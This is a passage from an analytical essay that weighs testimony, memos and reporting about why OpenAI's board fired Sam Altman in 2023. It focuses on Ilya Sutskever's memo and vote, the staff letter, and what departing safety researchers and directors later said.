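2. Something connects the later event to that person's state of mind. It may be their own later conduct, a cause that moved both them and the people who acted later, or an older record that the event brought to light.
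3. The event would have been clearly less likely under the best rival explanation, including the explanation that the act itself brought the event about.
4. Whoever draws the inference dates each piece of evidence by when somebody wrote or said it, and gives less weight to memories than to contemporaneous records.
5. Events that share a cause, or that set each other off, do not count as independent confirmations.

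## What does Sutskever's exit show about his vote?

Sutskever voted to fire Altman, wrote down his complaints about Altman before the vote, and has since answered questions about them under oath. His resignation from OpenAI in 2024 therefore matters only if it adds something to that record. Without the record, his resignation would probably be the best evidence among the departures that safety was a reason for the firing, because he co-led the Superalignment team and nobody would have to infer a director's reasons from someone else's resignation.

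### The memo

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. He recalled that he had already been discussing Altman with the directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He collected some and sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He thought the appropriate action was "termination".

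On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The lawyers asked him about several later parts. The positions in this table are based on the page numbers the lawyers used.

| Part of the memo | Page (of 52) | What Sutskever alleged | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | 2 | The start-up incubator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Management |
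| "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | 4 | Altman misreported a colleague's view of a safety review | Honesty, safety procedure |
| "Pitting People Against Each Other" | 13 | Altman set senior staff against one another | Management |
| The researcher Jakub Pachocki | 21 | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would run | Honesty, management |
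| "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | 37 | Altman retaliated after Murati gave feedback | Management |

The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. "Jason" was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati later testified, as Harrison Dupré reported, that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip such a review. This is probably the same episode.

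Of the five parts, only the one about the DSB concerns a safety procedure. The next heading the lawyers mentioned comes nine pages later, so the DSB episode takes up at most about a sixth of the memo, unless Sutskever returned to safety in parts they did not ask about. Even in that part, the complaint in his heading is that Altman lied to a colleague about the safety review.

Sutskever's focus on office politics, which took up most of his 52 pages, is more telling because of who he was writing for. Toner and McCauley both came from effective altruism, so they were the obvious people to tell if he thought Altman was reckless about the risks of AI.

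However, D'Angelo had asked for screenshots, and two contradictory messages from a chief executive are easier to capture in a screenshot than a long disagreement about how fast to release products. So the memo is good evidence of what Sutskever held against Altman, but it can't rule out other grievances that he raised only in conversation.

One entry in Sutskever's memo fits badly with the idea that he belonged to a safety faction. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. He testified that his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

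Most of the evidence came from Murati, including most or all of the screenshots. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review or to Lightcap about Y Combinator. He also hadn't asked Brockman about a claim that Stripe, Brockman's earlier employer, had essentially fired him. He said it "didn't occur to me". He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told Eddy, "Back then, I thought I knew it," and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

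This weakens the memo as proof that Altman lied. It weakens the memo much less as evidence of why Sutskever voted to fire him, since Sutskever could have acted on a false belief, and he testified that he had "fully believed" Murati. He also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers did not have a copy when they questioned Sutskever, so the deposition reveals little about whether that memo discussed safety.

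### The vote and the reversal

The directors voted 4–0 and relied partly on the memo, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). When Sutskever spoke to staff that Friday about the board's duty to the mission, he sounded much loftier than the memo, which has 52 pages about executives and their quarrels. But the memo fits his other reported remark, that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI.

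Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react. He testified in 2025 that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. By the Monday after the firing, he had posted his regret and signed the staff letter against the board.

Sutskever seems to have regretted the consequences of the firing rather than his opinion of Altman. In his post he wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, but he did not withdraw any accusation. At the trial in May 2026 he explained why he had supported Altman's return: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," as quoted in Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a last, desperate attempt.

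Sutskever's reversal is nearly as easy to explain if safety was one of his reasons for the vote as if it was not. By Monday, the alternative to reinstating Altman had become Altman at Microsoft, with most of OpenAI's researchers and no nonprofit board above him. A director who thought Altman might endanger humanity could reasonably have preferred to have him back at OpenAI, even if that director would never have reinstated him just to save the company.

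Money is another possible explanation. Sutskever's shares would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he had worried about losing them that weekend. Sutskever answered, "I was not concerned," but there is no way to check this.

### The farewell and the new company

Sutskever announced his departure on X on 14 May 2024. He called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki, who was taking over as chief scientist. He said he was leaving for a project he found "very personally meaningful".

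It is probably unwise to take the post literally, because it is hard to reconcile with the memo's account of Altman as a habitual liar. Read literally, it would be evidence against a safety motive, since someone who had voted to remove Altman as a danger to safe AGI is unlikely to be confident six months later that he would deliver it. Leike, who had led the same team, published nearly the opposite opinion three days later.

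Sutskever also had a strong reason to be polite. When he wrote the post, OpenAI was still using exit agreements that banned criticism and threatened people's equity. Whether or not he signed one, he risked losing a stake that was probably already worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The post may show that he wanted no further fight with Altman, but it is poor evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's safety work.

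In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that would build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. They promised to insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures". That promise seems very likely to be a comment on OpenAI, and it is the part of his later conduct that best supports the view that he had fallen out with Altman over products and safety.

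Still, the company reveals little about his values that was not already public. Sutskever had been warning about superintelligence since at least July 2023, when he and Leike announced the Superalignment team. The June announcement adds a distaste for commercial pressure, which he could have acquired or strengthened after the vote, while OpenAI went on without him. A new laboratory also needs to distinguish itself from OpenAI when it asks investors for money. Calcalist reports that this one has raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

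When Molo asked him under oath what his new company was for, Sutskever said it was "to do a new and different kind of research" and did not mention safety. He said he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that seemed "more suitable for a new company". This matches his farewell post fairly well. It is an ordinary reason for a scientist to leave, and also one that would offend nobody.

### "What did Ilya see?"

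Sutskever's exit prompted Fortune to raise this question again. The theory behind it was that an alarming discovery, usually thought to be the rumoured breakthrough Q*, had turned him against Altman. If that were right, his exit would be excellent evidence about his vote, because the same discovery would have caused both.

Two years after the firing, an article in The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*, returned to the question of what Sutskever had seen and looked for an answer in the newly public testimony. As far as the memo shows, he had seen mostly screenshots from Mira Murati. None of the parts of the memo that the lawyers asked about in the deposition concerned a breakthrough.

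The dates also count against the theory. Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been considering Altman's removal, and he said, "At least a year," so a discovery in the autumn of 2023 can't have given him the idea. His job would have made him think about where the technology was going, and he may have seen alarming research as well. But people proposed the theory because the vote had not been explained, and the memo explains it without a secret discovery.

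### What he said under oath

"At least a year" also rules out some less unusual explanations for why Sutskever first wanted to remove Altman. It means he had the idea by about November 2022, around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT and some eight months before it set up the Superalignment team, so the team's shortage of computing power cannot have started it. The developer conference of November 2023, which reportedly infuriated him, and the argument over reviewing GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced there, also came too late. Any of these might have added to an existing grievance.

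Sutskever told Eddy that "planning" was the wrong word for that year, because removing Altman "didn't seem feasible". He had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came after several directors left in quick succession. The timing of the vote therefore depended heavily on who was on the board, so it is risky to look for the vote's cause in other events at OpenAI that month, as many people did.

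By his own account, Sutskever disagreed with the other directors the weekend after the firing. He testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not recall.

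Sutskever's opposition to merging with Anthropic is modest evidence that safety was not his overriding concern that weekend. Anthropic's founders had made safety central to their company's identity, and a director who had fired Altman mainly to put safety first might have welcomed them. The evidence is only modest because Sutskever had other reasons to object. He had helped to build OpenAI and had thought Amodei's earlier demands unfair. Asked why he opposed the merger, he said only, "I just didn't want to." His opposition is not evidence about Toner's motives.

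Sutskever also disagreed with the remark that had so angered staff in November 2023, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He said Toner had made it. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'". Only weeks before the vote, he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for her, as a director, to publish an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He discussed her possible removal with Altman and at one point supported it. He may have been humouring Altman, whom he was hoping to remove, but he doesn't come across as Toner's ally in a safety campaign.

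On 11 May 2026 Sutskever testified for about an hour before the jury in Musk's lawsuit. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) summarised his reasons for the vote as longstanding concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style. He came closest to a safety motive when he said, as quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" is not "conducive to reach ...".

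It matters when he first made this connection. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) presents it as testimony, and adds that the grand goals included the creation of safe AGI. Piedmont Exedra instead places similar words in the memo, where Sutskever would have accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Words written in 2023 would show that he was worried about safety at the time, while a statement first made in 2026 would be a recollection, and perhaps an answer to a lawyer who had brought up safety himself. Two of the three outlets treat it as testimony, so it is safer to count it as that.

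The meaning is much the same either way. "Any" is a broad word, and executives without correct information would also ruin a space programme or a car company. Sutskever's complaint was about honesty and management, and he thought bad management would put safe AGI, among other things, at risk. That falls well short of the popular story in which he and Altman fought over how fast to release products, but it is still related to safety, because OpenAI existed to build safe AGI.

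### How far to trust the testimony

Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. WIRED puts the value of OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, so he owned a little under 1% of it. Musk sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI had paid the whole amount, Sutskever's share of the loss would have been roughly $1.2 billion. Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

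OpenAI was probably also paying for his lawyers. When Molo asked who was paying them, Sutskever said he wasn't sure and had received no bills, but it was probably OpenAI "because I don't know who else it would be". It is odd that a witness with billions of dollars had not found out. But companies often pay legal costs for former directors and executives, so the payments may mean little.

These interests gave Sutskever a reason to go easy on Altman, yet he confirmed under oath that he had thought Altman was a persistent liar and had wanted him gone. That testimony is more believable because it went against his interests. He also had a reason to play down safety, since Musk's side was arguing that OpenAI had neglected it. His failure to name safety as a main reason for wanting Altman gone therefore deserves less weight, as does the harmless explanation he gave for leaving.

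Not all of Sutskever's testimony suited OpenAI, and WIRED thought he had helped Musk's argument that Altman was the wrong person to lead such a company. He told the jury that the Superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". He could naturally have gone on to complain about how OpenAI had treated the team, but none of the reports say that he did, or that he connected the team with his vote.

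Sutskever's memory is another problem, because he gave the deposition nearly two years after the vote and testified at trial seven months after that. He could not remember exactly what D'Angelo had said when asking for the memo, and he was unsure even of the month in which he had resigned. Reuters and Calcalist made his account firmer than it was by reporting that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In the deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. This suggests that he was unhappy and saw no way to act, rather than that he spent a year campaigning against Altman.

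Sutskever's testimony and his memo agree where they overlap, and the memo does not depend on his memory or on the value of his shares in 2026. He wrote it for the three independent directors and took precautions against a leak. He could have lost his job if Altman had found out.

### What the exit adds to the memo

Most people in Sutskever's position would have left within months, even if they had voted to fire Altman only because they thought him dishonest and a bad manager. Within a week of the vote, Sutskever had lost his board seat and Altman, whom he had called a liar, was running the company again. Sutskever never went back to work. According to WIRED, he and Brockman, once "joined at the hip", tried to repair their friendship, but a lawyer for OpenAI said that he had been estranged from both Brockman and Altman ever since.

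If fear about safety was also among Sutskever's reasons, he would still have lost the vote, the seat and the friendships, and he would have been only slightly more likely to leave. His resignation is therefore very weak evidence about whether safety was among his reasons, even though he cast the vote himself. The memo came to light through Musk's lawsuit, not through his resignation.

When Sutskever could work on anything he liked, he founded Safe Superintelligence to work on the same problem as before the firing. That makes it a little easier to believe that safe AGI was one of the "grand goals" he had in mind when he worried about Altman's management. But the evidence that this worry affected his vote comes from the memo and the testimony. According to these, his main reasons were Altman's dishonesty and his treatment of other executives, and safety mattered mainly because a dishonest chief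 executive would put it at risk.

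## What did those who left in 2024 do during the 2023 crisis?

On Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the firing, Jan Leike posted that OpenAI's board should resign. He co-led the Superalignment team, so he should have been one of the directors' most natural allies if the firing had been an open conflict over safety. Six months later he quit, complaining that the company put products ahead of safety. Of the others who left in 2024, some had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return and a few had refused. Most of those who have explained their choice did so long afterwards.

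### Who signed and who refused

Leike did not sign the letter, although both it and his post called for the directors to resign. The letter also demanded that Altman and Brockman return, and someone could want the directors to resign without wanting that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, also thought the directors should go and also refused to sign the letter. In Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, recorded soon after the team broke up, he said that by Monday morning the directors "had lost too much credibility and trust with the employees". He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. It did ask for two new lead independent directors, but he may have meant that the whole board should be independent. He named "Andrej and Jan" as the most senior people who had not signed, presumably Andrej Karpathy, a researcher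 who left in February 2024, and Leike.

William Saunders, another member of the team, had not signed when the count reached 702 of about 770 employees. He may have been among the dozens who signed later.

Leike and Saunders had both worked on a 2023 paper about using one AI model to explain the inner workings of another, a kind of research that many people hope will make AI safer. Nine of its ten authors still worked at OpenAI during the crisis. When 702 people had signed, only five of those nine were among them, including Sutskever. If each of the nine had independently been as likely to sign as the average employee (about 91%), the chance of four or more holdouts would have been less than 1%. But the nine were colleagues who probably talked to each other, so their decisions weren't independent, and people found the pattern only by searching the list for one. The pattern suggests that some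 safety researchers were more reluctant to sign than other staff, but it doesn't show why. One of the other holdouts had "liked" Leike's post, so reluctance to sign did not necessarily mean support for the directors.

Other people who worked on alignment supported Altman. John Schulman did so during the crisis, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. This is consistent with his later defence of the company's leaders. Voss, an engineer whom OpenAI had hired in 2019 to work directly on alignment, posted on 21 November that Altman and Brockman had "earned my trust, over and over and over again" (Voss, 2023). Voss is not one of the ten leavers discussed earlier, but the post is useful because it dates from the crisis, before anyone knew Altman would return.

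| Person | The letter | View of the board or Altman | When they gave that view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Did not sign | The board should resign | 20 November 2023 |
| Aschenbrenner | Refused | The board should probably resign, but the letter had flaws | 2024 |
| Saunders | Had not signed at 702 signatures | Not stated | – |
| Campbell | Signed | Altman's return would hold OpenAI together | May 2026, under oath |
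| Murati | Signed | OpenAI might fall apart without Altman | Deposition, played in May 2026 |
| Sutskever | Signed | OpenAI would be destroyed otherwise | May 2026, under oath |
| Voss | – | Trusted Altman and Brockman | 21 November 2023 |

By the end of that Monday, 97% of employees had signed, so we can reasonably assume that anyone who left in 2024 signed unless something suggests they refused. That assumption is a little less reliable for safety researchers.

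### Campbell's reason for signing

Rosie Campbell, the policy researcher who left in late 2024, testified in May 2026 that she had signed the letter because she feared OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft if Altman did not return, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She expected Microsoft to care even less about AI safety, and had understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

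She signed a letter threatening the same move to Microsoft that she said she feared. Signing it was consistent with that fear if she expected the threat to work, because nobody would have to go if the directors gave in.

By this account, Campbell supported Altman's return partly for safety reasons. Her signature therefore doesn't show that she was satisfied with his safety record. She was comparing OpenAI under Altman with the same researchers at Microsoft, and she could have preferred the first while thinking poorly of both.

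Campbell gave this explanation two and a half years after signing, as a witness for Musk. By then she was a critic of OpenAI, which gave her some reason to remember signing a letter for Altman reluctantly. But she also testified against Musk's interest, saying that his own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Her explanation also fits the timing, since Microsoft's job offers were available that Monday.

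### Murati's change of side

Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in September 2024, supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then helped bring him back. She is the clearest example of someone who had serious complaints about Altman but still signed the letter, though she wasn't one of the safety researchers.

She said in her deposition that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. If her account is accurate, she may not have thought she was changing sides. An executive can complain to the board about her boss hoping the directors will restrain him, without wanting him fired.

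The documents shown at the trial make this harder to accept. Field wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that they "mostly confuse her own story". According to a summary of that article, Murati was talking with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the directors' decision to remove him. Perhaps she agreed with the decision at first and changed her mind when she saw the staff's reaction, or was staying on good terms with both sides until she knew who would win. Her fear of a collapse is believable in either case, since most of the company was threatening to leave.

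Murati signed a public demand for Altman's return within days of the directors using her screenshots against him, so it is risky to infer anyone's opinion of Altman from their signature.

### Money and pressure

Employees also had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. For many of them it was a rare chance to turn their equity into cash. If OpenAI fell apart, their shares would be worth little. This gave safety researchers the same reason to sign as everyone else, whatever they thought of Altman. Aschenbrenner had less to lose from a cancelled sale, since none of his equity had vested even by the time OpenAI fired him the following April.

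Nobody has shown how many people signed the letter for the money. Money was not decisive for every safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner later refused to sign exit agreements that would have secured their equity, though their cases are unusual.

Employees may also have feared the consequences of not signing. In the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter compared the letter to elections in communist countries where the ruling party wins 99% of the vote. The commenter argued that if Altman returned, anyone who had refused would be on a short public list of people who didn't like the boss. The commenter admitted to having no data on OpenAI, but the list would have been short, since only 23 names were missing by Monday night. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so", though he did not describe the pressure.

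Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. She had not been on the calls herself. But Murati said that employees had pushed for Altman's return on their own, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Both accounts could be true, since employees who were already angry may also have received calls encouraging them.

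In *OpenAI #8* (2024), Zvi argued that later events had made the signatures nearly worthless as a measure of support, writing that "you simply do not know how many people actually believed what they signed." Aschenbrenner said that before firing him, OpenAI had questioned him about the Superalignment team's loyalty and about what he did "during the OpenAI board events". Zvi also thought that a large share of those who refused to sign had left within six months. If refusing was dangerous, he reasoned, many people must have signed to protect themselves.

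Zvi is right that signing under pressure reveals little about what someone believes, but his evidence for the pressure is weaker than he suggests. Nobody who signed in November 2023 could have known what OpenAI would ask Aschenbrenner the following spring. We know about that interview only from Aschenbrenner, who said that a major reason for his dismissal was the security memo he had sent to directors. He also said that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before firing him, which suggests it did not have a policy of punishing everyone who refused. The best-known refusers are mostly people who left and then talked about it, and someone who refused and still works at OpenAI has little reason to say so publicly.

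### What the signatures show

Some safety staff may have signed the letter despite seeing a conflict over safety. Campbell signed partly because she was worried about safety, and Kokotajlo has said that he was already worried about OpenAI's culture before the firing. Voss and Schulman, however, may have seen no conflict. Signing the letter did not require endorsing Altman's record on safety. Its main charge, in a passage quoted by Hetzner and Ivanova, was that the directors "do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and someone who thought Altman was careless about safety could agree with that charge.

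The evidence better supports a more modest inference, that the directors and the safety staff were not openly allied against Altman. If they had been, at least some of the safety leaders should have defended the firing. Leike instead told the directors to resign. His post is better evidence than a signature because he wrote it himself and was willing to leave his name off the letter. He worked closely with Sutskever, so if the directors had fired Altman over safety, he was one of the people they had most reason to tell. Either they did not tell him, or what they told him did not persuade him that they should stay. By that Monday, he may also have thought their position was hopeless regardless of their reasons.

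This is evidence against an open conflict between two camps. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about the directors' motives, because directors who acted partly over safety but didn't say so would have faced much the same revolt.

Fear of collapse was probably a major reason for signing, but the signatures don't show that it was the only one. The board had explained almost nothing, and the letter complained that the directors had provided no evidence. Campbell, Murati and Sutskever have all said under oath that they signed for roughly this reason. But they did so years later, after leaving the company, when it would have been awkward to say that they had simply wanted Altman back. Voss's praise is from the time and does not mention a collapse. The 747 people who signed could have done so from any mixture of fear, loyalty, anger at the directors and hope of selling their shares.

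### What the leavers could have known

Even senior executives did not understand the directors' reasons that weekend. Fortune (2023) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the firing "took us all by surprise" and that executives had spoken to the board several times to try to understand it. Murati had given the directors much of their evidence, yet she was still asking them for a better justification. Researchers on the Superalignment team or in the policy department probably knew no more than she did, unless a director confided in them.

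Staff could read press reports of a dispute over safety, but Lightcap had denied that explanation in his memo. So they had to decide whether to believe anonymous sources or a named executive who had talked to the board.

Helen Toner did not publicly explain the firing until 29 November, more than a week after employees signed the letter. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. Those who left in 2024 had by then her short post and the summary of WilmerHale's findings, both of which were public.

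Those who left did know first-hand how OpenAI had treated them. In a New York Times passage that Zvi quotes, Kokotajlo said he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed. This resembles the directors' complaint that they could not rely on what Altman told them. It is evidence about Altman, but it bears on the vote to fire him only if Kokotajlo told a director about the conversation before November.

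Aschenbrenner did take a complaint to the board. He told Patel that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a major security incident, he sent it to "a couple of board members", who apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. He said OpenAI's HR department gave him a formal warning for contacting the board members. More than a week after the interview, Zvi had seen no response from OpenAI.

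Aschenbrenner did not name the directors or say whether he sent them the memo before or after November. If he sent it before the vote, at least two directors had heard a serious complaint about security from a member of the Superalignment team, and had perhaps learned that the company punished him for telling them. That would make it more plausible that safety contributed to their loss of trust in Altman.

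## What did later testimony and documents add?

Most of what outsiders know about the directors' reasons came out between May 2024 and May 2026, much of it through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Some of this evidence was written at the time, mainly in emails and memos that became public years later. The rest is what people recalled after they knew how things had turned out.

Most objections about hindsight do not apply to records made at the time. A complaint about OpenAI's priorities from the spring of 2023 cannot have been influenced by Altman's firing, his return, or the collapse of the safety teams, because none of these had happened yet. But a director who recalls in 2025 that safety worried her in 2023 may be affected by the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

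Old emails can still mislead, because someone chose which ones to publish and the writers may have been wrong at the time. Early on the Sunday after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues the company's "best understanding of what was going on", which began with Sutskever. Internal Tech Emails published the message and promised in the headline to explain why the board "really" fired Altman. But Microsoft had received one minute's warning, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said of that weekend, "I couldn't get anything out of anybody." Scott's email is good evidence of what Microsoft believed two days after the firing, but much weaker evidence of why four directors voted to fire Altman.

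### Leike's message to the board

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Jan Leike had written in an email to members of OpenAI's board that "OpenAI has been going off the rails on its mission." He said the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else", followed by making its models more capable, "with alignment and safety coming third". He also warned that companies like Google were learning from this to release products faster and ignore safety problems.

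The article doesn't give the email's exact date, and nobody has published the email with its date. The article places it after the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and describes it before the argument over GPT-4 Turbo that autumn and the decision to fire Altman. The remark about Google fits the spring best, because Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week after GPT-4 came out. So Leike very probably wrote the email before the vote, perhaps more than six months before.

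The recipients are also uncertain, because Farrow and Marantz say only "members of the board". Leike is unlikely to have complained only to Altman and Brockman, who ran the company he was complaining about, and Sutskever, whom he could speak to at work. At least one independent director probably received the complaint, though it is unclear which.

If that dating is right, Leike made nearly the same complaint in the email before he had lost anything, so his 2024 thread did not project a recent disappointment onto earlier years.

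It is harder to reconcile with his optimism on podcasts that summer. He may have been more candid in private, or the new Superalignment team and its promised computing power may have reassured him for a while. He told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

The email also shows that at least one director had probably been given a reason to worry about safety before the vote, which the departures alone could not show. It doesn't show that the worry changed anyone's vote. The head of alignment at an AI company might well tell the board that alignment deserves more attention, and directors could agree but fire the chief executive for another reason. In the sentences that Farrow and Marantz quote, Leike complains about the company's priorities but does not accuse Altman of lying, which was the directors' public complaint.

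The nearest thing to a director's response is an email the article quotes, in which Tasha McCauley told the rest of the board that it "should be increasing its level of scrutiny". Farrow and Marantz don't date this email either, or say what prompted it, and they describe other incidents that could have prompted it. But if McCauley was reacting even partly to complaints like Leike's, she was treating safety as a reason for closer oversight. A chief executive who then obstructed that oversight would have given her a reason to fire him that involved both safety and oversight.

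### Other records from before the vote

Toner was checking what Altman said about safety eleven months before she voted to fire him. Farrow and Marantz report that at a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let customers train the model further for their own purposes and another that made it a personal assistant.

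As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefings. Farrow and Marantz cite internal messages as evidence of the directors' growing concern about such episodes, but do not say which details come from messages and which from interviews.

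News reports from the trial disagreed about whether Sutskever had linked Altman's conduct to safe AGI in his 2023 memo or only on the witness stand. Farrow and Marantz had read his memos, and their article described them a month before he testified. In that description, they quoted him as concluding that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The phrase therefore probably dates from 2023, which makes it more likely that safety was on his mind when he voted, although his main complaints were about dishonesty and management.

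Other events of 2023 had little to do with safety. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts a deposition in which Toner described several of them, published after the court unsealed thousands of pages that January. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to say that Adam D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on other companies' language models. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing models would disqualify someone, and Quora was not training any. Toner came to think that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun supervising OpenAI more actively.

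D'Angelo had also asked the board about OpenAI's start-up fund after some investors questioned him at a dinner. The directors then learned that Altman owned the fund, though he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all told him this was inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

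These are among the few pieces of evidence about D'Angelo, whose vote is otherwise the least explained of the four. They suggest he had reason to worry about conflicts of interest and his own board seat. However, they come from Toner's memory of emails, which anyone with access to the full record could check.

The departing directors' terms also fit these complaints. According to The New Yorker, they agreed to resign only if there was an investigation of the allegations against Altman, including that he had set executives against one another and concealed his financial entanglements. People on a call with him after the firing said the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. Altman does not recall the exchange.

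### Did the directors' account move towards safety?

Toner and McCauley said very little about safety before Leike's thread of 17 May 2024. In November 2023, Toner wrote that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Toner and McCauley then said in a joint statement that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable in a company building AGI.

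Nine days after the thread, they argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot govern themselves. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety protocols. They also reported that senior leaders had told the board he cultivated a "toxic culture of lying". They cited the departure of safety-focused staff as a bad sign for the company, so they had the events of that month in mind.

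Toner gave more detail two days later on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She accused Altman of lying to the board and said he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked. She also said executives had shown the board evidence of his "lying and being manipulative in different situations" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

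The new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers rejected the claims in a reply in The Economist at the end of May. They wrote that the WilmerHale review had found no safety concern that made it necessary to replace Altman, and that he had been highly forthcoming during their six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

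Taylor and Summers addressed both whether safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman and whether they motivated the board. The first question does not settle the second, because directors can act on a concern that does not make their action necessary. On motive, Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. But Toner and McCauley had complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety procedures, which lawyers could easily have classed as a matter of trust. Even if Taylor and Summers were right that Altman was later candid with them, that is little evidence of how he had treated the old board.

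Their reply depends on a review that few people can examine. According to people who spoke to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale never wrote a report and gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor said there had been "no need for a formal written report". Some of the lawyers defended the review as independent and careful, but an employee they had interviewed complained that they cared about the board drama, not the history of Altman's integrity.

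The two men also had a stake in the matter, because criticism of Altman's reinstatement was criticism of their own work. During the November 2023 negotiations, Altman texted Nadella to propose that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the board and that "bret handles the investigation". McCauley later testified that she had doubted that Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman.

Toner and McCauley gave their fullest accounts in depositions in 2025. In the passage Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision to fire Altman.

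| Incident put to McCauley | Concerned Altman's honesty or disclosure? | Concerned safety? |
|---|---|---|
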